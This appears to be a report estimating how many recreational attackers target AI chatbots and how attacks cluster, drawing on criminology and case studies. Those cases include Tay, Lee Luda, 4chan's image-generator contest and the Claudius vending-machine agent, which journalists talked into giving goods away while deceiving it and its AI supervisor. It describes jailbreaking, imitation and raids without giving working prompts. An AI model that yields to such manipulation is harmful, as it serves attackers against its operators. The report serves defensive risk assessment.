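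### A fixed share or a moving one

If personality fully explained attacks for fun, the number of recreational adversaries would be the number of users multiplied by the share with a taste for such attacks. A system with a million users, 0.1% of whom had that taste, would face about 1,000 recreational adversaries in quiet and busy months alike. Bans would shrink the group if people could not easily return, because few others would want to take their place. If the attacks depended only on situation, the number would vary with how bored people were, how much publicity the system was getting and whether anyone had recently shown how to beat it. Bans would then do much less, because the next viral post would bring in new people.

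The evidence fits a mixture of personality and situation better than either alone. Let *c* be the share of users who attack whatever the circumstances, *v* the share who would attack only in some circumstances, and *a* the fraction of that second group who are active at a given time. The total share of attackers is *c* + *va*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 0.1% and *v* is 5%. In a quiet month *a* might be 1%, which gives a system with a million users 1,000 committed attackers and 500 occasional ones. If a widely shared jailbreak raised *a* to 20%, there would be 10,000 occasional attackers, and the total would rise from 1,500 to 11,000 with no change in anyone's personality.

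A developer that counted its attackers in the quiet month would underestimate the peak about sevenfold. A small trial before release could lead to the same mistake, because it would come before most of the publicity. The risk also depends on how many new methods attackers find. Someone who pastes in a template adds an attempt but no new method, and the 1,000 committed attackers may well find most of the new ones.

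The trolling studies can't supply values for *c*, *v* or *a*. The 23 people who liked trolling best are a poor basis for *c*, since they enjoyed upsetting other people and a jailbreaker may not. Cheng and colleagues' 68% is an even worse basis for *v*, because their participants had to post something and could be counted as trolls for going off topic. The studies do give a reason to expect the number to change, and some idea of what would change it.

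After a jailbreak gets wide publicity, developers could check their own records to see how many of the accounts trying it had tried others before. If most had, a fairly fixed group was responding to the news. If most had not, the publicity was drawing in new people. Banned users who return under new names would be counted as new, so the check would tend to overstate how much the group changes.

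## How opportunity shapes the number of attacks

Personality and mood affect how many people would like to attack an AI system, but how often they do it also depends on what they can reach and whether anyone is watching. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson built a theory of crime around these conditions in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979). In their routine activity theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. Ordinary people can be guardians as well as police officers, and a neighbour looking out of the window is often enough.

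Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why crime in the United States rose between 1947 and 1974, while incomes and education improved and poverty fell. If poverty was the main cause of crime, crime should have fallen too. They argued that the rise came from changes in daily life. More women had jobs and more people commuted, so more homes were empty during the day, and those homes now contained televisions and stereos that a burglar could carry. Their main test, described in Simply Psychology's *Routine Activities Theory*, compared crime rates with the "household activity ratio", a rough measure of how many homes were empty. The two rose together over about three decades. On this account, burglary could increase without anyone becoming more inclined to burgle, although national trends can't show that any particular burglary happened because a home was empty.

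Four features determine how suitable a target is. Value is how much the offender wants it, visibility is how likely they are to notice it, access is how easily they can get to it, and inertia is how hard it is to carry away. A portable television is suitable on all four, while a piano is too hard to carry away.

### A chatbot as the target

In attacks by recreational adversaries, the AI system is the target. Criminologists have already applied the theory to AI in other roles. Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, treats AI as a tool for fraudsters who trick people into handing over money or passwords. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) treats the AI model as the offender and tests whether it takes fewer shortcuts after reading that a human auditor reviews every file change.

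Access to a public chatbot is close to total, because anyone with a phone can open an account and try an attack at any hour. Visibility comes from advertising, news coverage and the jailbreaks that people post. Inertia is harder to apply to a chatbot, because an answer has no weight and copying it doesn't remove it from the model. The nearest equivalent is probably refusal training, which makes forbidden text hard to extract even when nobody is watching, much as bolts make a television hard to steal from an empty hotel room.

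If that comparison is right, a developer's refusal training is a feature of the target, whereas monitoring and account bans are guardianship. The difference matters most for models that people can download. The refusal training comes with the file, but the developer can't monitor what happens on somebody else's computer, so the user can attack the model with no guardian present.

Criminologists also distinguish three roles in preventing crime. Guardians protect the target, place managers run the setting, and handlers influence the potential offender, as a parent or friend might. An AI company acts as both guardian and place manager for its own chatbot. It has little to do with the handlers, who might be moderators of a forum where jailbreakers meet, and improving its monitoring alone does not change their influence.

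### When the defence is part of the prize

The value of a successful attack depends heavily on the attacker. A fraudster wants text they can use in a fraud, whereas a recreational adversary may want a surprising output, an audience or the satisfaction of beating a famous defence.

A stronger safeguard could therefore make a system more attractive to some of the people it is meant to stop. Getting past a safeguard that everyone calls unbreakable is a bigger achievement than getting past one that any beginner can beat, so a player who wants an achievement might choose the harder system. The same safeguard could put off fraudsters, who gain nothing extra from the difficulty and would rather go somewhere easier.

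The idea that difficulty attracts recreational attackers is an inference from what jailbreakers say they enjoy, not an established finding. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of research on online offenders, supports it indirectly by listing intellectual challenge among the things that can affect who attacks a target and why. Research on website defacement, in which hackers replace a site's pages with their own message, suggests that attacking difficult targets is not the only way to show off. *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks* (Van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt, 2020) studied defacements of Dutch sites. According to MSUToday (2020), the news service of Holt's university, the study covered more than 100,000 cases from 2011 to 2017 and found that defacers often tried to hit as many sites as possible as fast as possible. Hitting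 thousands of sites at once shows more skill than hitting one. Attackers who compete on volume have good reason to pick weak targets, so a hard target might deter some attackers while attracting others.

A developer could test the inference with its own records by measuring the share of accounts making their first attempt. A simple count of attempts would be misleading because a harder safeguard makes each person try more times before succeeding, so attempts could rise without any new attackers. The developer could isolate the effect of difficulty by quietly strengthening the safeguard for a random half of its users and comparing the two halves. It could isolate the effect of fame by comparing launches that advertised their safeguards with launches that got as much press for other reasons. If the inference is right, the advertised safeguards should draw more first-time attackers per user.

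### Warnings on computers built to be attacked

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on an inexpensive form of guardianship, a warning banner. The researchers set up computers only to be broken into. In the first experiment, at a large American university in spring 2011, each computer let an intruder in only after a certain number of login attempts. Intruders were randomly assigned to computers with or without the warning, which prohibited unauthorised use, mentioned criminal penalties and announced that the system was monitored. They could come back for 30 days.

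The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in the second. Intruders who saw the warning were no more likely to leave immediately, and intrusions on the computers that displayed it were shorter but no less frequent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime-prevention programmes, gives a slightly lower total for the first experiment, with 520 intrusions on the 42 computers with a warning (about twelve each) and 451 on the 44 without (about ten each).

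Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tried a shorter message, saying only that the system was under surveillance and all activity was recorded. Over seven months they logged 2,942 intrusions on 660 computers. CrimeSolutions concludes that the message had no significant effect on whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit or on whether they came back. Wilson and colleagues are more positive, because intruders who saw it were less likely to type commands during longer first visits. This comparison is unreliable if the message also changes how long people stay, since the intruders who stay long after seeing it may differ from those who stay long without it. In a further trial, intruders who saw a warning were as likely as others to look around the system and to change who could open its files. CrimeSolutions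 rates warning banners "Ineffective".

These are randomised trials with real intruders, which is far better evidence than a survey. But the intruders only saw a banner saying that a guardian existed. Nobody interrupted them, so the trials can't show what happens when a company cuts people off. They suggest that telling chatbot users someone may review their conversations would do little to reduce the number of attempts, though it might shorten some of them. Maimon and colleagues also found that the warning shortened repeat visits less on computers with a lot of bandwidth. Those computers were presumably more useful to intruders, so people may ignore a warning more readily when they want the target more.

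The results are weak evidence about a well-known AI system. The researchers did not record why anyone had broken in, and some of the "intruders" may have been automated programs, which a warning would not deter. The computers also had no reputation, so breaking into them would have impressed nobody. According to START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Maimon thinks the findings apply to most computers but not to government or financial networks, because those attract more sophisticated hackers. A leading AI model may have more in common with those networks than with an anonymous university computer. An AI company could resolve much of this uncertainty by showing a warning to a random half of the accounts it flags and comparing how many in each half try again.

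### A publicised launch in numbers

The share of users who are willing to attack gives a number of people. To estimate a number of attacks, an assessor can multiply three quantities:

attacks = users × occasions per user × chance of an attempt on each occasion

Each session with the system is one occasion for an attack. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a million users who each open it 20 times a month, and someone tries to get past its safeguards in one of every 10,000 sessions. That makes 20 million sessions and 2,000 attacks a month.

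The company then launches a new version with a lot of publicity. The number of users triples to three million, each opens the chatbot 30 times in the month because it is new, and the chance of an attempt in each session doubles to one in 5,000 because people have read about it. There are now 90 million sessions and 18,000 attacks, nine times as many attacks as before. If the chance had stayed the same, there would still have been 9,000. A team that tracked only attacks per session would see a doubling and might plan for twice the work, but the people reviewing flagged conversations would face nine times as many attacks.

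The average also doesn't show who the new users are. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) describes how criminologists distinguish crime generators from crime attractors. Crime generators are places that have a lot of crime because they have a lot of people, such as a full car park during a concert. Crime attractors, such as jewellery shops, draw people who come to commit crimes. A launch could act as either. Suppose the original million users behave as before and two million newcomers open the chatbot ten times each. If the newcomers came for help with homework and attempt a jailbreak in one session out of 50,000, they add 400 attacks to the original 2,000. If they came because they had heard that nobody could break the system, and attempt it in one session out of 500, they add 40,000. A forecast of user growth would be the same in both cases.

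The number of new attackers can change within weeks. Maimon and Howell found that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, reports of website defacements by first-time hackers rose from an average of 3.41 a day in February to 6.31 a day in April. This is consistent with Cohen and Felson's argument that changes in people's daily routines affect crime, since the pandemic suddenly changed the routines of millions. The two averages can't show whether people had more opportunity, because they were at home with a computer, or more motive, because they were bored. They also cover only website defacement, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect when an AI company launches a product.

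### Objections to the theory

Routine activity theory, which has been used to explain burglaries of empty houses, may not work online. In *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, Yar (2005) accepts that many of the theory's concepts carry over to the internet but argues that important differences limit its usefulness. The theory depends on people and targets coming together in particular places at particular times. Online, there is no distance to travel, sites appear and vanish, and activity lacks the regular rhythm that lets criminologists predict when a town's streets will be empty. If every offender is always equally close to every target, their coming together explains very little about crime.

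Miró-Llinares and Moneva answer that people still meet targets online, though in different ways. A fraudulent email can sit in an inbox until its victim opens it, and a forum or a private message channel counts as a place because it has its own visitors and its own degree of supervision. Their reply works well for chatbots. A user and a chatbot exchange messages directly on a service that one company runs, which is a more straightforward meeting than most online crime involves. Yar's objection still has some force, because a system that everyone can reach at any hour has no equivalent of the empty street. The theory can help an assessor think about why attacks rise after a launch, but it is much less helpful for predicting which users will attack.

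The survey evidence is mixed. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) used answers from 9,161 people to test which parts of the theory predicted who became a victim. According to Simply Psychology's summary, visibility mattered consistently across six kinds of cybercrime, accessibility and people's own caution mattered for some, and value and protective software had almost no measurable effect. The victims were private individuals, not companies, so the weak result for software is little evidence about how well an AI developer's classifiers work. The visibility result is at least a reason to take publicity seriously.

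Another complaint is that the theory is circular. *Routine Activities Theory* (Steinmetz, 2025), a critique in *Victims & Offenders*, argues that some of the theory's conditions merely describe what targets and guardians are. If an analyst calls a target suitable because someone attacked it, and says no capable guardian was present because the attack succeeded, no crime could count against the theory. An analyst can avoid this by asking how suitable the target looked to the offender, but Steinmetz argues that this makes the theory indistinguishable from older ideas about offenders weighing the pros and cons of a crime. He still finds the theory very useful for describing crime, and advises researchers to treat it as an "approach" instead of a complete explanation.

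The multiplication above has the same weakness. An assessor who calculates the chance of an attempt by dividing last month's attacks by last month's sessions will always get the right number of attacks for last month. The formula only becomes a prediction when the assessor writes down all three quantities before a launch, based on evidence other than the attacks they are trying to predict, and then checks the result against the attacks that occur. A developer could test the theory's other terms the same way, by recording how much press a system has had and how much of its traffic anyone monitors, then checking whether those measures forecast attacks on the next system.

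Motive is the most serious difficulty in applying Cohen and Felson's theory to recreational attackers. Cohen and Felson "take criminal inclination as given" (quoted in Yar) and assume that there are always enough people willing to offend. This simplification is fair for theft, because nearly everybody can use money, but much less safe for people who attack for fun, whose interest can come and go. Critics have long held that the theory suits crimes for gain better than crimes of impulse or emotion, such as vandalism.

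Howell, Burruss and colleagues (2019), in *Website Defacement and Routine Activities*, found direct signs that motive changes how attackers respond to opportunity. They used hackers' own statements to separate recreational defacements from political ones. Guardianship and some features of the target were related to the recreational attacks but not to the political ones. If that is right, routine activity theory may suit recreational attackers better than its critics would expect, and a developer could influence these attackers by changing the conditions they face. However, the study compared countries and measured guardianship by a strong military presence. Few recreational attackers probably consider a country's military before defacing a website, so something else about those countries may explain the result.

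Assuming that motive stays constant is most reasonable over short periods, but even during a launch week, publicity can give people a motive by persuading them that beating the new system would be worth boasting about. An assessor would need records from earlier launches to estimate how much this publicity raises the chance of an attempt.

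## When many people attack one system together

An expected number of attacks per month doesn't show how they are distributed within the month. Reviewers might handle 18,000 attacks spread evenly over the month, but the same number in one weekend could overwhelm them. Whether attacks bunch together depends largely on whether the attackers know about each other.

Attempts are independent when each person decides to attack without knowing what the others are doing. A student in Ohio and a clerk in Leeds might try to jailbreak the same chatbot on the same evening, but neither would have acted differently if the other had gone to bed. Imitation starts with a visible success. Somebody posts a screenshot, and people who see it try the same thing, though nobody asked them to. In an organised raid, somebody picks a target and calls on others to attack it, either immediately or at an agreed time.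 A raid can begin before anyone has succeeded, whereas imitation can't, so the order of events helps to tell them apart. (Standing communities that trade jailbreaks all year can produce any of these patterns.)

### Why copying and coordination change the arithmetic

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 2,400 independent attempts a day, with the same average of 100 an hour at all hours. Chance alone would push the count above 130 in only about one hour a month. A company whose staff can review 150 flagged conversations an hour would almost never fall behind.

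Now suppose that 1,000 people agree to attack at eight o'clock. The day's total rises by about 40%, but the count for that hour rises from 100 to 1,100. The reviewers end the hour with 950 conversations unread, and since they have spare capacity for only 50 an hour, they need another 19 hours to catch up. If a serious misuser's conversation is in that queue, the reviewers might not read it until the next day.

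The chance of harm changes too. The earlier figure of 63%, for a thousand attempts at one-in-a-thousand odds, assumed that the attempts were independent. If a thousand people paste the same text into the same system, it will tend to work for all of them or for none. If their outcomes match exactly, the same odds give a 99.9% chance that nobody succeeds and a 0.1% chance that everybody does. The average number of successes is one with or without independence, but an assessor who assumed independence would overestimate the chance of any success and miss the possibility of a thousand at once.

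People copy what they have seen work, so an attempt's chance of success jumps after the first visible success and stays high until the developer fixes the weakness. If that chance rises to one in two and 2,000 people copy the method before the fix, about 1,000 of them succeed. A raid can also make the first success more likely, because participants who tell each other what has failed repeat fewer failed attempts.

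How much risk people add by copying a successful attack depends on the type of harm. A single success may be enough if it gives weapons instructions to someone who intends to use them, and copying adds risk mainly by spreading the method. The harm from abusive images grows with the number of pictures and viewers, so the people who copy the attack may cause most of it.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, the company's vice president for research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

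BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes users imitating one another, possibly alongside a coordinated raid. Once it became clear that the chatbot, Tay, would post almost anything, other users joined in, including one whose exchanges the article reproduces. Word also spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and factions of both communities took part. With or without a raid, a company looking at its own records would see many accounts using the same trick within a few hours, so it could easily mistake copying for coordination.

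*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that Microsoft should have been ready for the attack on Tay. Software that learns from the public always has this sort of vulnerability, the paper argues, so its developers should expect trouble even if they can't predict its form. It also argues that if staff had monitored Tay closely, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets and the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded.

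This would have worked particularly well against imitation, since people can't copy a success they never see. But Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in those 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. At ten seconds per tweet, Microsoft would have needed about 17 people working without a break to approve every tweet before it appeared. That seems affordable for a company of Microsoft's size on launch day, but much less so permanently.

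### Lee Luda

The South Korean start-up ScatterLab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on 23 December 2020. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* reports that more than 750,000 people used it in less than three weeks. A week after the launch, a post about sexualising Luda on Arca.live, a forum with mostly male users, caused a public controversy. People on such forums also posted guides to getting sexual replies, with screenshots as proof. Readers could copy the method whenever they liked, so the attacks look like imitation rather than a raid.

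ScatterLab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said he had expected the abuse. According to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), he denied that it was a repeat of Tay, saying that Luda would not immediately learn from its conversations with users. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021), however, describes users as training Luda to produce hate speech.

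If Kim was right, the two cases carried different risks. Tay had a single public account, so whatever one user got it to post could reach everybody. Luda's users each had a private conversation, so one person's success reached others only as a screenshot or a guide. Luda's hostile remarks about minorities may also have come from the roughly 10 billion private messages ScatterLab used to train it, in which case they could have appeared without an attack.

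The abuse was only part of the reason the service shut down. ScatterLab defended Luda on 8 January 2021 and suspended it on 11 January. Oh writes that the suspension came only after the controversy had grown to include privacy breaches. Luda had been giving users real names, addresses and bank account details. An assessor who attributed the whole shutdown to forum users would be blaming them for the company's handling of private data.

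*Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examined 639 screenshots that users posted to a forum about Luda in the first eight days of January. In 104 of them (16%), the user was friendly in the chat but mocked or disparaged Luda in the post's title. In another 49 (8%), the friendliness seemed sincere. In more than half of the posts, the researchers couldn't judge whether the user was sincere, and they agreed least often about who was being two-faced.

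The users chose which screenshots to share, and the researchers stopped collecting before a mass of outsiders arrived after the publicity, so the percentages may not describe those newcomers. Still, the percentages suggest that not everyone on the forum was an attacker. A companion paper on the same conversations, *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, adds that what people typed did not necessarily reflect why they were testing the chatbot. Counting offensive conversations would therefore give a developer only a rough idea of how many users had come to attack.

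### The contest behind the Taylor Swift images

The daily contests on 4chan that led to the sexual images of Taylor Swift in 2024 combined a raid with imitation. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database describes a 4chan thread that encouraged people to evade the safeguards of several named image generators, told them to share what worked, and wished them luck. Like a raid, the thread had chosen targets and a call for attackers, but it set no time for the attack, and participants could copy each other's successes for weeks.

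According to Bloomberg, the images appeared on 4chan in early January, then moved to Telegram and finally to X. One image stayed on X for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views. Almost none of those viewers can have taken part in the contest, so the number of contestants would have been a very poor guide to the harm. A model of this risk needs a separate estimate of how far the results spread.

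X responded by blocking searches for Swift's name, which may have slowed the spread but did not change the image generators. Changing the generators might not have stopped the contestants for long either, since Bloomberg reports that they regarded new restrictions as just another obstacle. A fix usually ends imitation because the copied method no longer works, but in a contest to beat the filter, it can prompt contestants to look for another method.

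### Fifty cars in a dead-end street

In the clearest raid among these cases, 50 people went to what they called San Francisco's longest dead-end street at dusk one day in July 2025 and all ordered a Waymo driverless taxi at the same time. The raid involved no jailbreak. Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer known for other pranks, organised it and called it the first "Waymo DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a website with requests until it stops working.

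According to Carscoops, nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee (SFist, *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack*, 2025), or about $250 for the whole group. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026) reports that the company disabled rides until the next morning. The shutdown covered only the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025).

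Each of these orders was an ordinary request, so a red team that tested requests one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The disruption came entirely from the timing. The same could happen to a chatbot if a crowd sent it questions all at once that its rules allow but that take a lot of time and computing power to answer.

Walz guessed that the load on Waymo was much like the end of a big concert, according to Futurism. The comparison is fair, and it means a company that prepares for honest crowds has already dealt with part of the problem. But Waymo can look up in advance when a concert will end, which it can't do for a prank.

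Futurism contrasts Walz with Safe Street Rebel, an activist group that disabled Waymo cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The activists wanted to push back against technology companies taking over the city, so they would have had more reason to return the next week than Walz's group, which had already had the fun of being first.

### A vending machine in a newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic invited *The Wall Street Journal* to test a vending machine run by Claudius, a version of its Claude model. According to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with journalists through the workplace chat service Slack. The journalists had permission, so they weren't recreational adversaries, but their test shows what can happen when a group attacks a system its members share.

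Claudius at first refused to buy a PlayStation 5, but then the newspaper opened the chat to about 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, needed 140 messages to talk Claudius into an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All" (Briefly, *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*). Another, Rob Barry, persuaded it to cut every price to zero (FlowingData, *AI vending machine gets tested*, 2025). Claudius eventually bought a PlayStation and gave it away.

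The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports losses of more than $1,000 in three weeks, after which the team ended the experiment. Adding a second AI system as a supervisor didn't prevent the losses, because the staff deceived both the agent and its supervisor.

One person's persistence was enough to get free goods for the whole newsroom. If each journalist had used a separate machine, Long's 140 messages would have emptied only one. An assessor of a shared system should therefore consider the most persistent member of the group, who can compromise the system for everyone even if the average member gives up after two messages.

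The Decoder suggests that the failure may have come from the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. If so, a crowd can weaken a shared system simply by sending it a lot of text, and the chance of success per attempt rises with the number of people even if they never coordinate. The test can't confirm this, because the people making later attempts had also seen earlier ones work. It also used a 2025 model, so the losses are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

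A much larger wave of imitation began on X around the turn of 2026, when users asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women into sexualised images. Many made their requests in public replies, so other users could see what to type and what Grok produced. X restricted the feature in January, after several governments objected. Many of these users don't fit the definition of a recreational adversary, because Grok produced the pictures without their having to defeat a safeguard. Counting their requests as attacks would inflate the number of attackers, but an assessment that ignored them would miss most of the harm.

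### Calls to raid online meetings

Zoombombing means joining an online meeting to disrupt it, and it spread when schools and offices moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *A First Look at Zoombombing*, Ling, Balcı and colleagues (2020) collected calls to attack instead of the attacks themselves, which let them find many raids that nobody joined and that rarely make the news. They searched 4chan, and a random 1% of all tweets, for links to ten meeting services between January and July 2020. They read the posts and identified 123 threads on 4chan and 95 tweets in English that called for an attack. They counted doubtful cases as harmless, so the true numbers are probably higher.

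Most of the calls to disrupt meetings, in 86 of the 4chan threads (70%) and 78 of the tweets (82%), seemed to come from insiders, people with a right to be in the meeting. The targets were mainly online classes, and the insiders were typically students who invited strangers to disrupt their own lesson. Some told the strangers which names to use so that the teacher would let them in. A password does little to prevent this, because the student shares it along with the link. Ling and colleagues recommend giving each participant a personal link that only one person can use.

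The figure for Twitter is less reliable than the one for 4chan. The researchers treated a password as a sign of an insider, and 64 of the 95 tweets included one, but a stranger could have copied the link and password from elsewhere. On 4chan, only 20 threads included a password, and the researchers relied more on phrases such as "my class".

The distinction between insiders and outsiders means little for a public chatbot, because anyone can open an account. It matters more for AI systems that a school or company runs for its own members, such as the newsroom's vending machine. A single member could let a crowd into such a system, and the operator would need individual accounts to find out who did it.

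The calls also gave defenders almost no warning. On 4chan, 93% of the calls targeted a meeting already in progress, as did 98% on Twitter. Half of the 4chan threads were active for less than five minutes, and where participants reported back, the attack seemed to be over within 20 minutes. A developer that watched forums for planned raids would probably learn of most of them too late. A chatbot is always open, so people attacking one have even less reason to plan ahead.

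Many calls to attack failed. Of the 100 4chan threads that opened with one, 46 got no reply. In 20 threads users refused to join, sometimes with the site's stock answer that they were "not your personal army". In 24 threads people reported problems, such as a host who had locked the meeting, and only 15 of the 123 threads (12%) contained an account of a successful attack. The real success rate was probably higher, since people can join a meeting without posting about it afterwards, but it must still have been far lower than readers would guess from news stories about ruined lessons.

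### How often raids happen

The famous AI cases make raids seem more common than they are, partly because most of these cases weren't raids. Only the Waymo prank clearly had a chosen target, a recruited group and an agreed time. The 4chan contest had some of these features, and the attack on Tay may have had some too. The abuse of Luda and the wave of requests to Grok look like imitation, and the vending machine's attackers were guests. An assessor who counted all six cases as raids over ten years would overestimate the frequency of raids several times over.

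The cases are also famous because something went wrong at a well-known company, and journalists keep retelling them. Korean newspapers brought up Tay in 2021, and Fortune was still writing about the Waymo prank more than a year after it happened. Systems that nobody raided get much less attention. Microsoft had released similar chatbots in China and Japan, and according to BuzzFeed News, the company never saw anything like the attack on Tay there. To estimate the rate of such attacks, an assessor needs to count those systems too, along with the months in which nothing happened.

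However, some attempted raids go unreported, because people can organise them in private chats and a company that stops one has little reason to announce it. Attempts could therefore be common even if serious raids are rare. The Waymo prank became widely known only because Walz posted about it three months later.

The cases are more useful for deciding what to test. A developer could check whether its reviewers and servers would cope with 50 people acting in the same ten minutes, or with 70 people sharing one system for three weeks, even if it doesn't know how likely either is. It could also use its own records to retrace how a jailbreak spread and count how many people copied the method before the fix.

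To estimate how often raids happen, developers would have to define a raid in advance and then search their logs. The definition might be an hour with five times the usual number of flagged attempts, most of them from accounts with no earlier flagged attempts. This would also catch some bursts in which people copied a successful attack, so someone would need to check whether a call to attack came before the first success. Finding no raids would be less reassuring than it sounds, because if raids arrived at random at an average of one a year, a system would still have about a 5% chance of going three years without one.

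## Estimating how many recreational adversaries there are

The size of a raid, and of the ordinary daily load of attacks, depends on how many people are willing to attack. That number could be anywhere from a few thousand to hundreds of millions, depending on what counts as attacking. Very many people have tried at least once to talk a chatbot out of a refusal. Far fewer have spent ten hours on it, fewer still have found their own working method, and only some of those have published it.

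An assessor needs to count different groups for different purposes. The number of users who try to jailbreak a model affects how many flagged conversations reviewers have to read, while the number who publish jailbreaks affects how many new methods reach strangers. An estimate such as "a quarter of users jailbreak" might be roughly right for those who try and tens of thousands of times too high for those who publish.

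### Public communities

The most thorough count of publishers is in *Do Anything Now* (2023). Shen, Chen and colleagues collected prompts (the texts people type into a model) that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They used 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three websites where people trade prompts, and two existing datasets. To identify jailbreaks, they relied mostly on labels such as "Jailbreak" that users had attached. As a check, three people independently classified a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

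The collection contains 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that uploaded prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) shared only one. Another 28 accounts shared about nine each over more than 100 days, supplying roughly a fifth of the jailbreaks from known accounts.

This count misses the most careful people. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost their methods publicly, and the researchers could only look at servers they could find and join. People also moved to the prompt-trading websites, where about three quarters of new jailbreaks appeared from September 2023, so anyone watching only Reddit and Discord might have thought the hobby was dying out.

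It also includes people who don't belong. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks in the published data. (That is more than 1,405, probably because the same text could appear once for each place and date.) Only 938 of them, or 35%, were universal jailbreaks. More than a thousand were long role-play stories designed to produce explicit scenes, and their writers may simply want the scenes.

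Newer figures are much cruder. One of the three Reddit forums, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 229,000, about seventeen times as many, when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). But joining takes one click, and many members presumably only read. In the 2023 data, 183 accounts had shared jailbreaks there, or 1.4% of the membership. The same percentage of 229,000 would be about 3,100 people, though the share who contribute may well have fallen as the forum grew.

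### Conversation logs

Researchers can use logs to find people who try a jailbreak and never tell anyone. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT's models to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. In about a year they gathered a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. They then searched the conversations for seven well-known jailbreak prompts and found that each had between 45 and 531 users.

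If nobody used more than one of the seven prompts, the counts add up to 1,297 users, or 0.63% of the addresses. If everyone who used any of them also used the most popular one, the total is 531, or 0.26%. The share of users who tried any jailbreak must be higher, because the search missed everyone who used a different prompt or wrote their own. The share who did it for fun could still be lower, because at least three of the seven prompts, judging by their names, were for producing erotica.

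Two other searches found jailbreaks in similarly small shares of messages. Piet and colleagues searched about 19,700 prompts from the same log and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27%. They read only the prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from their test model, so they would have missed most failed attempts. Zeng and colleagues estimated 0.35% from a different log, whose users were there to test models.

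Studies that count whatever an automated filter flags report much larger percentages. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, published the log that Zeng and colleagues later searched. A filter flagged 54,427 of the log's million conversations, and they called any conversation with a flagged user message a jailbreak "attempt". Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined 2.2 million conversations from six collections and found toxic user messages in about 5%. They ignored intent because it is hard to measure. When they read a sample from the collections where they expected the most jailbreaking, most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts.

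A toxicity filter can flag a novelist's violent scene that was never refused and may miss a polite request for dangerous instructions, so its flag rate doesn't measure how common recreational adversaries are. Results also differ between filters. In WildChat, one filter flagged 8.1% of user messages and another 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Rates vary between services too. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of conversations that users had chosen to share publicly, found toxic user messages in 11% to 13% of conversations with Grok but only 3% to 4% of those with the search assistant Perplexity.

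The number of conversations is also a poor guide to the number of people, because a few heavy users can dominate a log. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that 2% of the people who wrote fiction in WildChat produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of the sample, but only 7.1% when the researchers kept one conversation per user. Jailbreaking in the same log looks concentrated as well. 211 users entered one of the seven prompts 3,903 times, so counting each use as a separate person would overstate the number of users by a factor of about 18.

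WildChat required no account, so even its "users" are approximations based on internet addresses. A university may share one address, and one person's phone may use several in a day. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which studied WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, describes WildChat's addresses as far less reliable for identifying people than Copilot's logins and cookies. It also reports huge, irregular spikes in WildChat's later traffic.

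Developers have better records, but the figures they publish don't show how many recreational adversaries there are. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The number of jailbreakers is very unlikely to have grown sixteenfold in a year. The 2026 total also includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and one person can lose many accounts.

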